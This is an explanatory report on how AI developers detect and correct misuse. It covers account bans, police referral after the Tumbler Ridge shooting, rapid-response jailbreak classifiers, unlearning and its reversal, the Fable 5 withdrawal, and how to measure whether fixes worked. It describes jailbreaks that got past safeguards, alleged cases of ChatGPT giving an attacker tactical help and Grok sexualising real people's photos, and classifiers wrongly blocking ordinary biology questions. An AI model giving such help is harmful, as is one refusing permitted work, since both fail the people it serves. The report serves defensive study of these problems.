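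Vetting also excludes some honest users. A self-employed security tester may do the same work as a large firm but have no compliance department to fill in the application. If vetting is slow or expensive, some of the defenders the developer wants to help will go without access.

### New rules for users and deployers

Monitoring can reveal patterns of misuse that the existing rules don't address, and Clifford notes that developers can then improve their policies. A developer might start with the usage policy, which binds everyone who uses the model. It can then give deployers instructions for their own products and put the important ones into contracts.

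A developer might, for example, respond to the case of the Chinese studio that ran invented people on dating apps with a rule that no one may present a model as human to paying customers. Because "present as human" is vague, the developer would also need to give deployers guidance, perhaps with a sample notice for each profile and instructions on what the character should answer when a customer asks if it is real. A new contract term could then let the developer inspect the app and cut off a company that ignored the guidance.

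The company behind an honest companion app would probably comply, because it has a business to lose and may not have thought about the problem. The studio would probably have ignored the rule, since it was already advertising its apps as fully human. With such a customer, a clear rule mainly lets the developer end the contract without a long argument about what was allowed.

It is hard to show that a new rule changes behaviour. Published cases of misuse are poor evidence because they include only people who broke the rules, not those the rules deterred. A better test would use the same detection methods to compare how often deployers did what the rule forbids before and after it was introduced. Neither Clifford's overview nor OpenAI's account of its enforcement includes such a comparison.

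### Warning other companies and the authorities

A ban protects the developer's service, but the harm often happens elsewhere. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers and influence operations. Several accounts had used ChatGPT alongside other tools, including social media accounts, while posing as a dating agency, law firms and US officials, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). Only the social media companies could remove the fake profiles, and a law firm can't warn its clients about an impostor until it hears of one.

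Companies can often give such warnings without sharing anyone's conversations. A web address, the name of a fake firm or a phrase repeated in its messages may be enough for another company to search its own records. Sharing the conversations is harder to justify. The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) cites legal experts who say that technology companies generally may not share users' private conversations with third parties without a judge's permission. The exceptions are extreme circumstances, such as images of child exploitation or an emergency that threatens death or serious injury.

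Companies can report many cases when they know what they are looking for. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. Threats of violence are much harder to sort. A novelist, a frightened teenager and a future killer might all describe a shooting to a chatbot, and a company can't confirm which of them is dangerous by matching a file against a list of known images.

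The Star reports that OpenAI set up an internal channel called AutoInvestigator in 2025, after a Tesla Cybertruck exploded. An automated system raises alerts there about users who seem to be moving towards more frightening behaviour. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* describes an earlier version of the company's rules. Human moderators would read a chat if the user signalled an intention to hurt someone else, and OpenAI might contact the police if the moderators found an imminent threat. It did not automatically refer cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

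### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, which described scenarios involving gun violence, and some recommended contacting the Canadian police, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI banned the account, but its leaders decided not to contact the police.

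On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. At the local secondary school she killed five students and an educational assistant, wounded about two dozen others and then shot herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) gives the same date and total of eight victims killed.

OpenAI went to the police after the attack (Associated Press, 2026). Once the attacker's name was public, the company discovered that she had opened a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching repeat offenders had missed. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, acknowledged this in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. She also wrote that OpenAI had not called the police earlier because reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later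 apologised to the town.

Who made that decision is in dispute. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), people present at the shooting filed 30 complaints on 2 September. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team was involved and denied that public relations played any part. In the statement Bond quotes, Kwon does not address whether some reviewers wanted to tell the police.

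British Columbia filed its own lawsuit in San Francisco later that month, also alleging that management had rejected the reviewers' advice. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, noted that no court had tested the province's claims. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the victims' claims, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia.

The conversations might settle part of this, but OpenAI has not published them and refused to give them to the province. In September, the magazine Mother Jones printed what it said were extracts, without disclosing its sources. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) summarises the magazine's claim that ChatGPT gave the attacker tactical advice and, on the second account, helped her get around its safeguards. If that is accurate, the model failed as well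 as the referral process, and banning accounts could not have corrected the model.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating, and in September ordered OpenAI to produce documents. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). The police appear to have had more cooperation, since they said in September that every company that received their requests had complied.

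### How OpenAI changed its test for telling the police

O'Leary's letter suggests that OpenAI had started relaxing its test before the shooting. She wrote, 16 days after the attack, that the company had begun working with mental health, behavioural and police experts "several months ago" to refine its criteria. OpenAI's June 2025 test looked for credible and imminent planning. Under the newer criteria, a case could qualify even if the user never mentioned the target, means and timing of an attack.

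O'Leary said OpenAI would refer the banned account if it discovered the account under the new rules. The letter does not mention a search of older bans for cases that the earlier, stricter test had excluded. Such a search might have brought Van Rootselaar's first account back to reviewers' attention, if the new criteria were in force in time.

The shooting, and a meeting with Canadian ministers two weeks later, did lead to further commitments. OpenAI promised to:

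- keep revising its referral criteria with the Canadian government and outside experts;
- set up direct contacts with Canadian police;
- improve its detection of banned users who return;
- periodically reassess the thresholds that its automated systems use to detect violence.

By 28 April, OpenAI's public account of its safety work included the more flexible test. It still uses the words "imminent and credible", so the main change is in the evidence reviewers need before they can call a risk imminent. Neither document gives the full scoring criteria, so outsiders cannot easily predict how reviewers would treat a particular case.

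Nor do the company's published totals show whether it now calls the police more often. They count requests that governments make to OpenAI:

| Requests from governments | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| For data other than content | 224 | 620 |
| For content | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency requests | 10 | 28 |

Emergency requests nearly tripled but still numbered only 28. An officer who asks OpenAI for data may also already know about the danger. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to one of the ten emergency requests it received. To judge the new rule, it would be far more useful to know how many cases OpenAI reported on its own initiative and what the police found.

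### Should companies call the police sooner?

British Columbia makes the case for a lower threshold in its lawsuit, saying that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police force, "could have prevented the tragedy." Nobody can know whether it would have. Eight months before the attack, officers would have had to take the report seriously, find the right person and have legal grounds to act. But the police could at least have combined the report with whatever else they knew, which OpenAI could not do.

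Another question is who should hold this power. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are the ones who profit from them. The Government of British Columbia (2026) has asked for national standards with clear reporting thresholds. paNOW's *Ottawa moves to bar kids under 16 from social media, regulate chatbots* (2026) reports that a federal bill introduced in June would place a duty to act responsibly on chatbot companies.

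Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, understands the desire to hold someone accountable but warns that making companies legally responsible for reporting private conversations would undermine privacy and encourage more corporate surveillance. Privacy advocates told The Logic (2026) that efforts to prevent another tragedy could expose Canadians' intimate exchanges with chatbots. People who fear a visit from the police may also stop telling chatbots about their violent thoughts, including people whom a chatbot might have persuaded to seek help.

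A lower threshold would certainly produce more false reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers read 50,000 flagged accounts a year, and 50 of them belong to people who will go on to attack someone:

| Test | Accounts referred | Future attackers among them | Other people | Share of referrals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 500 | 20 | 480 | 4% |
| Looser | 10,000 | 40 | 9,960 | 0.4% |

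The looser test finds 20 more future attackers but also refers another 9,480 people to the police who would have hurt nobody, or 474 for each extra attacker. That might be worthwhile if a referral leads to a quiet check of existing records. If it leads to armed officers at the door of someone in a mental health crisis, it could get people killed. The police might also start ignoring reports that are wrong 249 times out of 250.

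A company can decide separately how many private conversations its staff read and what they do after reading something alarming, but much of the argument conflates the two decisions. In the Tumbler Ridge case, employees had already read the conversations, so calling the police would have required no extra monitoring. The case therefore supports a lower threshold for police referral, at least where several trained reviewers independently see a danger, more strongly than it supports reading more people's chats. Geist's objection still has force, because a company that could be sued for missing a threat has a strong reason to read more.

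### Banned users who come back

Van Rootselaar's second account shows the main weakness of a ban. A banned user can open a new account, and the company can no longer monitor them unless it recognises that account. Leaving the first account open under observation would avoid this, but the company would then be knowingly serving someone it considers dangerous.

Organised groups can replace accounts even more easily. On 25 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned a cluster of Russian ChatGPT accounts that used VPNs to get past its access restrictions, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used to Run Influence Operation* (2026). The operators used the accounts to write posts and comments, mostly in English, for Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn, and told ChatGPT to hide any signs that a Russian speaker was behind them. The posts promoted the International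 Burke Institute, which calls itself an "expert community" based in Israel.

The institute's website, registered in February 2025, carried copied academic work, some of it attributed to the wrong person. It also published an index of national sovereignty that OpenAI said portrayed Russia favourably. The index ranked the United States first and Russia fourth, which may have made it look more credible than if it had ranked Russia first.

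OpenAI's ban removed only a small part of the operation. The operators had used ChatGPT for isolated promotional posts, and there was no evidence that it had written the website's articles. The ban did not affect the website, the index or the Telegram channels, which had about 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Almost any chatbot could write the posts, including one that the operators downloaded and ran themselves. They had also evaded OpenAI's restrictions once already, so they could probably have opened new accounts without much difficulty.

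OpenAI may have done more damage to the operation by publishing its findings than by banning accounts. Social media companies could then look for accounts that promoted the institute, and scholars could demand the removal of their copied work. The exposure was timely because the operation had reached only relatively small audiences, and OpenAI considered the apparatus behind it more significant than its reach. But the operators can also read the announcement and choose a new name.

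A simple calculation shows how much returning users matter. If a company takes *d* days to find a group, and the group takes *r* days to return after each ban, then:

share of time the group is active = *d* ÷ (*d* + *r*)

If the company takes 30 days to find a group, and the group returns one day after being banned, the group is active 97% of the time. Finding it in three days cuts that share to 75%. If the company also makes returning take ten days, for instance by checking identities or recognising the group's payment cards, the share falls to 23%. The operator of the virology platform returned to Claude within days of a ban, which suggests that *r*, the time taken to return, can be very short for a group with money and technical skill. It is probably much longer for a bored teenager, and in many such cases a ban may be enough.

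## Changing the safeguards, the features or the model

Banning one user does not stop others from misusing the model in the same way. A developer can instead change the system, but this affects everyone who uses it, including people who have done nothing wrong. Changes range from adding a sentence to the model's instructions to withdrawing the model entirely.

| Correction | What changes | Time needed | What it stops | What legitimate users lose |
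|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt change | The model's standing instructions | Hours | Casual misuse | Harmless answers that the instruction happens to cover |
| Input or output filter | A separate program that blocks exchanges | Minutes for a blocked word, a day or more for a retrained classifier | Misuse that resembles known cases | Requests that look like misuse |
| Removal of a tool or feature | What the model can do, such as browse the web | Hours, if the developer has built a switch | Misuse that needs the feature | The feature |
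| Further training | The model's parameters | Probably days or weeks, with tests | Requests the model learns to refuse | Some harmless answers |
| Unlearning | The model's parameters | Probably weeks, with tests | Use of particular knowledge, until someone restores it | Some related knowledge |
| Return to an earlier version | The whole model | About a day for GPT-4o | Misuse that only the newer version makes possible | Every improvement since |
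| Withdrawal | Access to the model | Hours | All use of the hosted model | Everything |

Even the broadest corrections can be quick to make. A company can switch off a hosted model in an evening, though it may need weeks to bring it back.

### Instructions, filters and features

If pupils start using a homework tutor to write insults about their classmates, the company behind it can add an instruction to the system prompt not to write about named pupils. Clifford cites research in which instructions of this kind reduced harmful output. OpenAI also first responded to the flattering version of GPT-4o by changing the system prompt. But a persistent user can often get a model to ignore its instructions, and the tutor might refuse to help a child write a birthday poem for a friend. Changing the prompt in a developer's own app also doesn't affect the products of deployers who write their own prompts.

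A filter can stop misuse even when the model would have complied with the request, but the developer has to decide whether to tell users when the filter acts. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a hidden safeguard that limited its help with building advanced language models. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). After users objected, the company apologised and made the safeguard visible.

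Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so the developer needs time to make it robust. Anthropic says a hidden safeguard can be narrower, and the developer can release it sooner with very few false positives. That may be true, but users who don't know about a restriction can't dispute it when it affects them by mistake.

Removing a feature is a cruder measure. Suppose fraudsters use an agent to send thousands of personalised emails. If the developer removes the agent's ability to send email, the fraudsters can still ask it for the text and paste that in themselves, but they will reach far fewer people. A charity that used the agent to thank its donors loses the feature too. O'Brien and colleagues list milder versions, such as limiting the tasks an agent can set itself, resetting sessions after a certain number of exchanges,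 or reducing how much text the model can consider at once. Each of these makes long automated jobs harder, including legitimate ones.

### How rapid response works

Classifiers often fail when a request arrives in an unfamiliar form. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested a widely used classifier on harmful requests disguised with three jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The classifier caught 50% of the requests that used one jailbreak, 20% for another and 12% for the third.

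Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed that developers accept that some jailbreaks will succeed, and concentrate on blocking each type soon after it appears. The method is a loop:

1. Staff collect a few examples of a jailbreak that worked.
2. A language model summarises the technique in each example, then writes many variants that apply it to other harmful requests.
3. The developer mixes the variants with harmless requests, so that the classifier also learns what to allow.
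4. The developer retrains the classifier on the mixture.
5. The developer adjusts the score at which the classifier blocks a request, to keep the refusal rate about where it was.
6. The developer tests the new classifier on attacks and harmless requests that it has not seen, deploys it if it does well, and watches for the next jailbreak.

Peng and colleagues tested five ways of using examples of attacks to block similar ones, including rules that look for patterns in the text and extra instructions added to the user's prompt. They used six known types of attack against three language models and generated 1,000 variants of each type. Retraining a classifier worked best. After the researchers had seen one example of each type, it cut the success rate of further attacks of the same types by 99.6%, and that of modified versions, which stood in for attackers adapting to the fix, by 93.6%.

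Most of the improvement came from the variants. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the original examples alone, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used all the variants. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped less. Attacks succeeded about 40% less often with the strongest model than with the weakest.

The classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. But the increase may be larger on other requests, because the researchers took the harmless training examples and the harmless test requests from the same public collection of chats. The researchers also created the modified attacks themselves. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker who knows how the loop works might design an attack to exploit it.

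Rapid response can only help if the developer notices the jailbreak, which will already have worked at least once. Peng and colleagues therefore consider it better suited to misuse in which each failure does little harm. A spammer who sends 50 messages before the fix achieves little, but someone who gets working instructions for a weapon may not need the model again. The developer also needs the conversations in which the jailbreak appeared. Partly for this reason, Anthropic requires 30-day data retention for customers who use Fable 5, although it says the policy has caused it problems with customers.

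### Rapid response in a commercial product

Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has used a version of this loop in its safety classifier since April 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A person confirms a new threat and supplies at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. If the threat is a new subject, such as help with gambling, the harmless examples cover that subject too, perhaps by discouraging gambling. Otherwise the classifier might learn to block everything on the subject, including harmless text.

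The software runs the current classifier on each example eight times. It keeps every example that the classifier ever gets wrong or seems unsure about, and only some of the easy ones. This concentrates the training on the classifier's actual mistakes, which can go in either direction:

| Test | Classifier | Harmful requests caught | Legitimate requests wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | March 2026 version | 42.6% | 17.8% |
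| Help with gambling | Updated version | 98.9% | 1.5% |
| A new way of disguising requests | March 2026 version | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| A new way of disguising requests | Updated version | 97.7% | 1.7% |

The March classifier missed most of the gambling requests. It caught nearly all the disguised requests, but only because it blocked almost anything written in that form. The correction for disguised requests therefore mainly helped legitimate users.

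A fixed rule decides what happens after training. It uses a score called F1, which is high only if the classifier catches most of the misuse and most of its flags are correct:

- if F1 on the new threat is below 90, the software generates new data;
- if it is at least 95, and no score on an earlier threat has fallen by more than 5 points, the update can go into production;
- in any other case, the classifier gets a round of corrective training.

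If a second attempt fails, a person takes over. Each round starts from the original base model, so engineers can discard a bad update completely.

The rule could in principle let old defences weaken gradually, because it compares each update only with the version before it. Five updates that each lost 5 points would lower the score by 25. In practice, the score on the first new threat fell only slightly over the next five updates, from 96.7 to 96.2.

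A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. Sangfor's staff previously needed 40 to 90 hours for each threat and could deal with three or four a month. In its first two months, the new system closed 14 of 15 threats. The exception was an attack in a language that the data-writing models handled poorly.

Two of the researchers work for Sangfor, and the tests draw on traffic from the company's customers. The researchers have published nine test sets, so outsiders can check the scores, but they can't check the record of 14 out of 15. The system also handles only single requests or single exchanges, so someone who spreads a harmful task over a long conversation might escape it.

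Fast fixes do little against misuse that nobody has noticed. Ming and colleagues tried a system that automatically retrains itself when requests look unusual, but it never reacted to political misinformation about territory because those requests looked like ordinary text. In Sangfor's experience, customers reveal most such gaps.

Other detectors look for a change in the traffic as a whole. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested one such detector 800 times. In 86.8% of the tests, the detector flagged the change and raised no alarm on matching traffic that had not changed. A person would still have to work out whether the change was misuse or something harmless, such as the start of exam season. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) updates itself weekly or monthly from published research and popular collections of jailbreaks, so it would probably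 miss a technique that criminals had kept secret.

### What newer classifiers cost

Besides producing false positives, a classifier uses computing power on every request. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, trained on examples generated from written rules about what to allow, cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. *Exstill* (2026) reports that they also increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic later put the increase in computing power at about 1% for Claude Opus 4.

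*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four classifier designs. The oldest checks the prompt and the answer separately, so an attacker can write a prompt that makes the answer look innocent by itself. The second reads the two together, which is more secure but takes more computation. The third screens every exchange with a small classifier and sends only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

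The newest design screens with a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the model already produces while it writes. This costs almost nothing. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

| Design | Computing cost (oldest design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found per 1,000 attempts | Share of real requests refused |
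|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and answer | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and clear. The improvement in security is less certain, because testers found only one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts on the newest design. At the oldest design's rate they would have found three or four, so luck could explain part of the difference. No tester found a jailbreak of the newest design that worked on all eight target questions. Paid testers found none for the third design either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, using considerable effort and automated tools.

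Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for the first system. The new design probably accounts for little of that drop, because their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

Wrongful flags still most affect people who work near a dangerous subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the first system wrongly flagged 1.5% of one set of chemistry questions but 26% of a harder set. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes.

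Anthropic also deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that only slightly defeats the classifier then gives the user access to the harmless requests in the margin, but not to the dangerous ones beyond it. Anthropic made the margin for cybersecurity requests much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Fable 5's biology classifier was also very broad. In a small test on the website seconds0, Fable 5 blocked 43 of 120 ordinary exam questions, including all 15 on high-school biology. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answered every question. Anthropic later rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new examples. Anthropic says the classifier now blocks far fewer harmless biology requests but still generally catches harmful ones.

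### Further training and unlearning

Instead of adding a filter, which leaves the model unchanged, a developer can train the model further on examples of how to respond, including refusals. This takes longer than retraining a small classifier because the developer has to check that the model hasn't become worse at other tasks. Clifford warns that the extra training can also lead models to refuse harmless requests.

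Changes to a model or its safeguards can substantially reduce harmful responses, but people may still get around them. OpenAI cut GPT-4's rule-breaking responses by 82% and spent six months on safety before release, but people bypassed the safeguards within 24 hours. O'Brien and colleagues point out that training on human ratings steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to give them.

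Unlearning tries to remove the ability. The developer prepares one set of material for the model to forget, such as methods for making a virus more dangerous, and another for it to keep, such as general biology. One common approach trains the model to do badly on the first set and well on the second. It adjusts the parameters to make this quantity as small as possible:

error on material to keep − *λ* × error on material to forget

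The weight *λ* sets how strongly the training pushes the model to forget. If it is too low, the model keeps the dangerous knowledge, and if it is too high, the model loses nearby knowledge as well. This happens because designing a vaccine requires much of the same virology as designing a weapon. Other methods scramble the model's internal response to a topic.

Training that stops a model from expressing a fact hasn't necessarily erased it. The model may have learned only to avoid the route that used to lead to the answer, and a little more training can reopen that route. Imagine a test with four choices per question, where guessing scores 25%. A model scores 70% on dangerous biology before unlearning and 25% afterwards. Someone then trains it on a few related facts, none of which answers a test question, and it scores 60%. The share of the lost ability that has returned is:

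(60 − 25) ÷ (70 − 25) = 78%

The new training didn't supply those answers, so most of them must still have been in the parameters. These numbers are invented, but the same comparison can show whether a real method has removed knowledge or only hidden it. Even complete removal isn't permanent if someone can train the model on the dangerous material again.

A developer can prevent much of this on a hosted model by controlling who may train it. O'Brien and colleagues include restrictions on customers' fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) among their corrections. But the developer could itself restore the ability by accident in a later update, so it would have to repeat the test after every update. And a model that no longer contains a fact can still use it if a user pastes it into the prompt or an agent finds it online.

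Restoring lost behaviour can be cheap when outsiders control the weights. Clifford cites a study that undid the safety training of several Llama models, which anyone can download, for under $200. The study reversed training to refuse requests, and reversing unlearning may cost a different amount.

### Going back a version

A developer that can't repair a new model quickly may be able to restore the old one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This works only if the old version is still ready to run and doesn't have the same weakness. Users lose the new model's improvements, which may include better safeguards against some other misuse. O'Brien and colleagues note that if nobody knows which versions have the problem, the company may have to withdraw several.

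The developer can also send only some requests to an older model. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request about cybersecurity or biology, it goes to Claude Opus 4.8. A biology student whose question is blocked still gets an answer, though from a less capable model, and other users keep using Fable 5.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers. Like the later 5.2 versions, the two shared an underlying model, and only trusted partners could use Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government had ordered the company to immediately suspend access for foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real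 time.

According to Fortune (2026), the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration.

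If that is right, the withdrawal took very little away from attackers. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the government gave no details of its concern in its letter, so the opposing case is hard to assess.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, which affects programmers who had nothing to do with the jailbreak. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the withdrawal. Rapid response can produce a classifier in a day, but the company also had to persuade the government that the classifier was good enough.

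### Who decides, and on what trigger

Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop almost every new release in the industry. The industry had no agreed standard to apply instead. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The current proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

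- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how little effort someone needs to turn it into an attack;
- how easily other people can find it.

A jailbreak's overall rating depends heavily on how the scores are combined, which Anthropic has not yet explained. Suppose each criterion is scored from 1 to 5, and a jailbreak adds almost nothing to existing tools and works for only one task, but is very easy to use and find. It would score 1, 1, 5 and 5. Adding these scores gives 12 out of 20, which looks serious, while multiplying them gives 25 out of 625, which looks trivial. Anthropic's description of the Amazon jailbreak resembles this example, so even an agreed list of criteria might not have settled the argument.

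A developer could decide in advance what would trigger restrictions on a model. In an example from O'Brien and colleagues, the trigger is clear evidence that someone has used the model to design a new and dangerous pathogen. Executives then hold an emergency meeting, limit the model to customers whose safety depends on it, and move everyone else to the previous generation until the company has fixed the problem.

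Some decisions can't wait for staff to meet. If a model starts to output the design of a pathogen, a filter has to stop it automatically, because the user would have read the answer by the time anyone saw an alert. Automatic rules work less well for threats that nobody foresaw, so staff also need the authority to act when no threshold has been crossed.

People with the authority to shut down a model may be reluctant to do so, since their company would lose money and customers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving more people that power. Any worker on Toyota's production line could pull a cord to stop it. Amazon's customer service agents can similarly remove a faulty product from sale.

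They also point to the trials of Covid-19 vaccines, where a company or an independent safety board could pause a trial after a participant fell ill. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to resume one of its trials. This makes stopping easier than restarting, which is sensible when pausing by mistake does much less harm than pausing too late. For a model that hospitals or power companies rely on, pausing by mistake could be more dangerous.

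### Businesses that depend on the model

Nuclear reactors, stock exchanges and lifts all have emergency shutdowns, and O'Brien and colleagues argue that AI developers need one too. The main objection, which they also set out, is that a shutdown can break every product a deployer has built on the model, and in some industries it could cause large economic losses or deaths. Customers may also move to a competitor, perhaps a less careful one. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days, before many businesses relied on them. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw models as more products depend on them.

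Fable 5 had also been available for only three days, but its withdrawal caused more trouble. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban, saying it had taken the best models away from defenders. Earlier that month, Anthropic had given more than 150 organisations access to Mythos. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said many companies with access had been using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. She warned that a blunt restriction could slow software repairs and push people towards less transparent workarounds.

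Preparation can reduce this harm. O'Brien and colleagues want developers and their customers to agree in advance what will replace the model if it becomes unavailable, such as an earlier version, ordinary software or a person. They also want contracts to explicitly allow the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, so that fear of a lawsuit doesn't delay an urgent decision. Forrester's *Total Recall* advises businesses to list every process that relies on a particular model, build software that can switch between providers, and test the replacement before they need it.

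A bank that had done all this could have moved its customer service to another model on the evening of 12 June. The order left Anthropic's other models available, so even switching to Opus 4.8 would have worked. A security firm that had chosen Mythos 5 because it was the best at finding vulnerabilities had no equal replacement. Customers still lose their service when a contract clause protects the developer from a claim.

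Exemptions for essential customers can fail too. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a company considers keeping its model available to approved customers during an attack, but decides against it because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts and continue. The customers have to fall back on weaker systems or human staff, who may be out of practice if the model has been doing their work for a year.

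For a few uses, no fallback is good enough. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, where it may be safer to limit the model's involvement from the start.

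## How to tell whether a correction worked

The 99% success rate of Fable 5's new classifier is good evidence about one technique, but it doesn't show whether people misuse the model less than before.

### Why detected cases fall

A company's first evidence is usually the number of cases it detects, which depends on two things:

detected cases = misuse on the service × share of that misuse the company detects

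Suppose a developer detects 1,000 cases of fraud in the month before a fix and 400 in the month after. Very different events could produce that drop:

| | Fraud on the service | Share detected | Cases detected | Fraud elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 2,000 | 50% | 1,000 | |
| After, if fraudsters gave up | 800 | 50% | 400 | No change |
| After, if fraudsters learned to hide | 2,000 | 20% | 400 | No change |
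| After, if fraudsters switched to another service | 800 | 50% | 400 | Up by 1,200 |

If the fraudsters switched, the developer has protected its own service, but the public is no better off.

A drop in detected misuse can have more than one explanation. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), noted that AI-assisted phishing had become less common among the 832 accounts Anthropic banned for cyber misuse, and concluded that attackers had moved on from it. That may be right, but the same drop would appear if phishers had become better at avoiding detection or had switched to a competitor's model.

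### Telling the explanations apart

A developer can directly measure how well it detects misuse by planting test cases. Staff might run 200 realistic frauds through ordinary-looking accounts without telling the reviewers. If the system caught 100 of them before the fix and catches only 40 now, weaker detection probably explains the drop in detected misuse.

Outside reports provide a second check, because victims may notice frauds unlike the planted cases. The useful figure is the share of reported cases that the company had already flagged. If that falls from 25 in 50 to 10 in 50, the company is missing more than it used to, even if the number of complaints hasn't changed.

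Outsiders can also measure misuse without relying on the company's detection. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, did this after people used Grok to undress pictures of real women. Its *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that 53% of 20,000 images that the Grok account on X produced around the new year showed people in minimal attire. By 13–14 January, the share had fallen below 10%.

The drop was real, but its cause is less clear. On 9 January X had limited image generation to paying subscribers, so different people were making the requests. X announced its technical measures only on 14 January. Its statement, quoted in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026), referred to "the Grok account". AI Forensics found that people could still make far more explicit images on Grok's own website and app, which anyone measuring only the account on X would have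 missed.

The definition of misuse also has to stay the same between measurements. According to The Decoder, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classed 65% of its sample of 20,000 Grok images as sexualised and estimated a total of about 3 million such images. With a random sample that large, the sampling error would be less than one percentage point. The definition of "sexualised" affects the result much more, so comparing this group's 65% with AI Forensics' later figure of 10% would exaggerate the improvement.

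Repeated tests of the safeguard show whether it still fails, regardless of how many people are trying to defeat it. The tester should run the same requests before and after the fix, along with new ones that the developer hasn't seen. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports that nine journalists tested Grok this way after X announced its measures, using photographs of themselves and each other clothed. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests.

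Grok's success rate for these requests fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few tests, a gap that wide would appear about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. X and xAI didn't say whether they had changed anything between the two rounds. Desmarais (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that Grok refused the one request Euronews tried on 20 January. That is even weaker evidence of a change, because if Grok complied with two requests out of three, a single test would still end in refusal a third of the time.

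### Following known offenders

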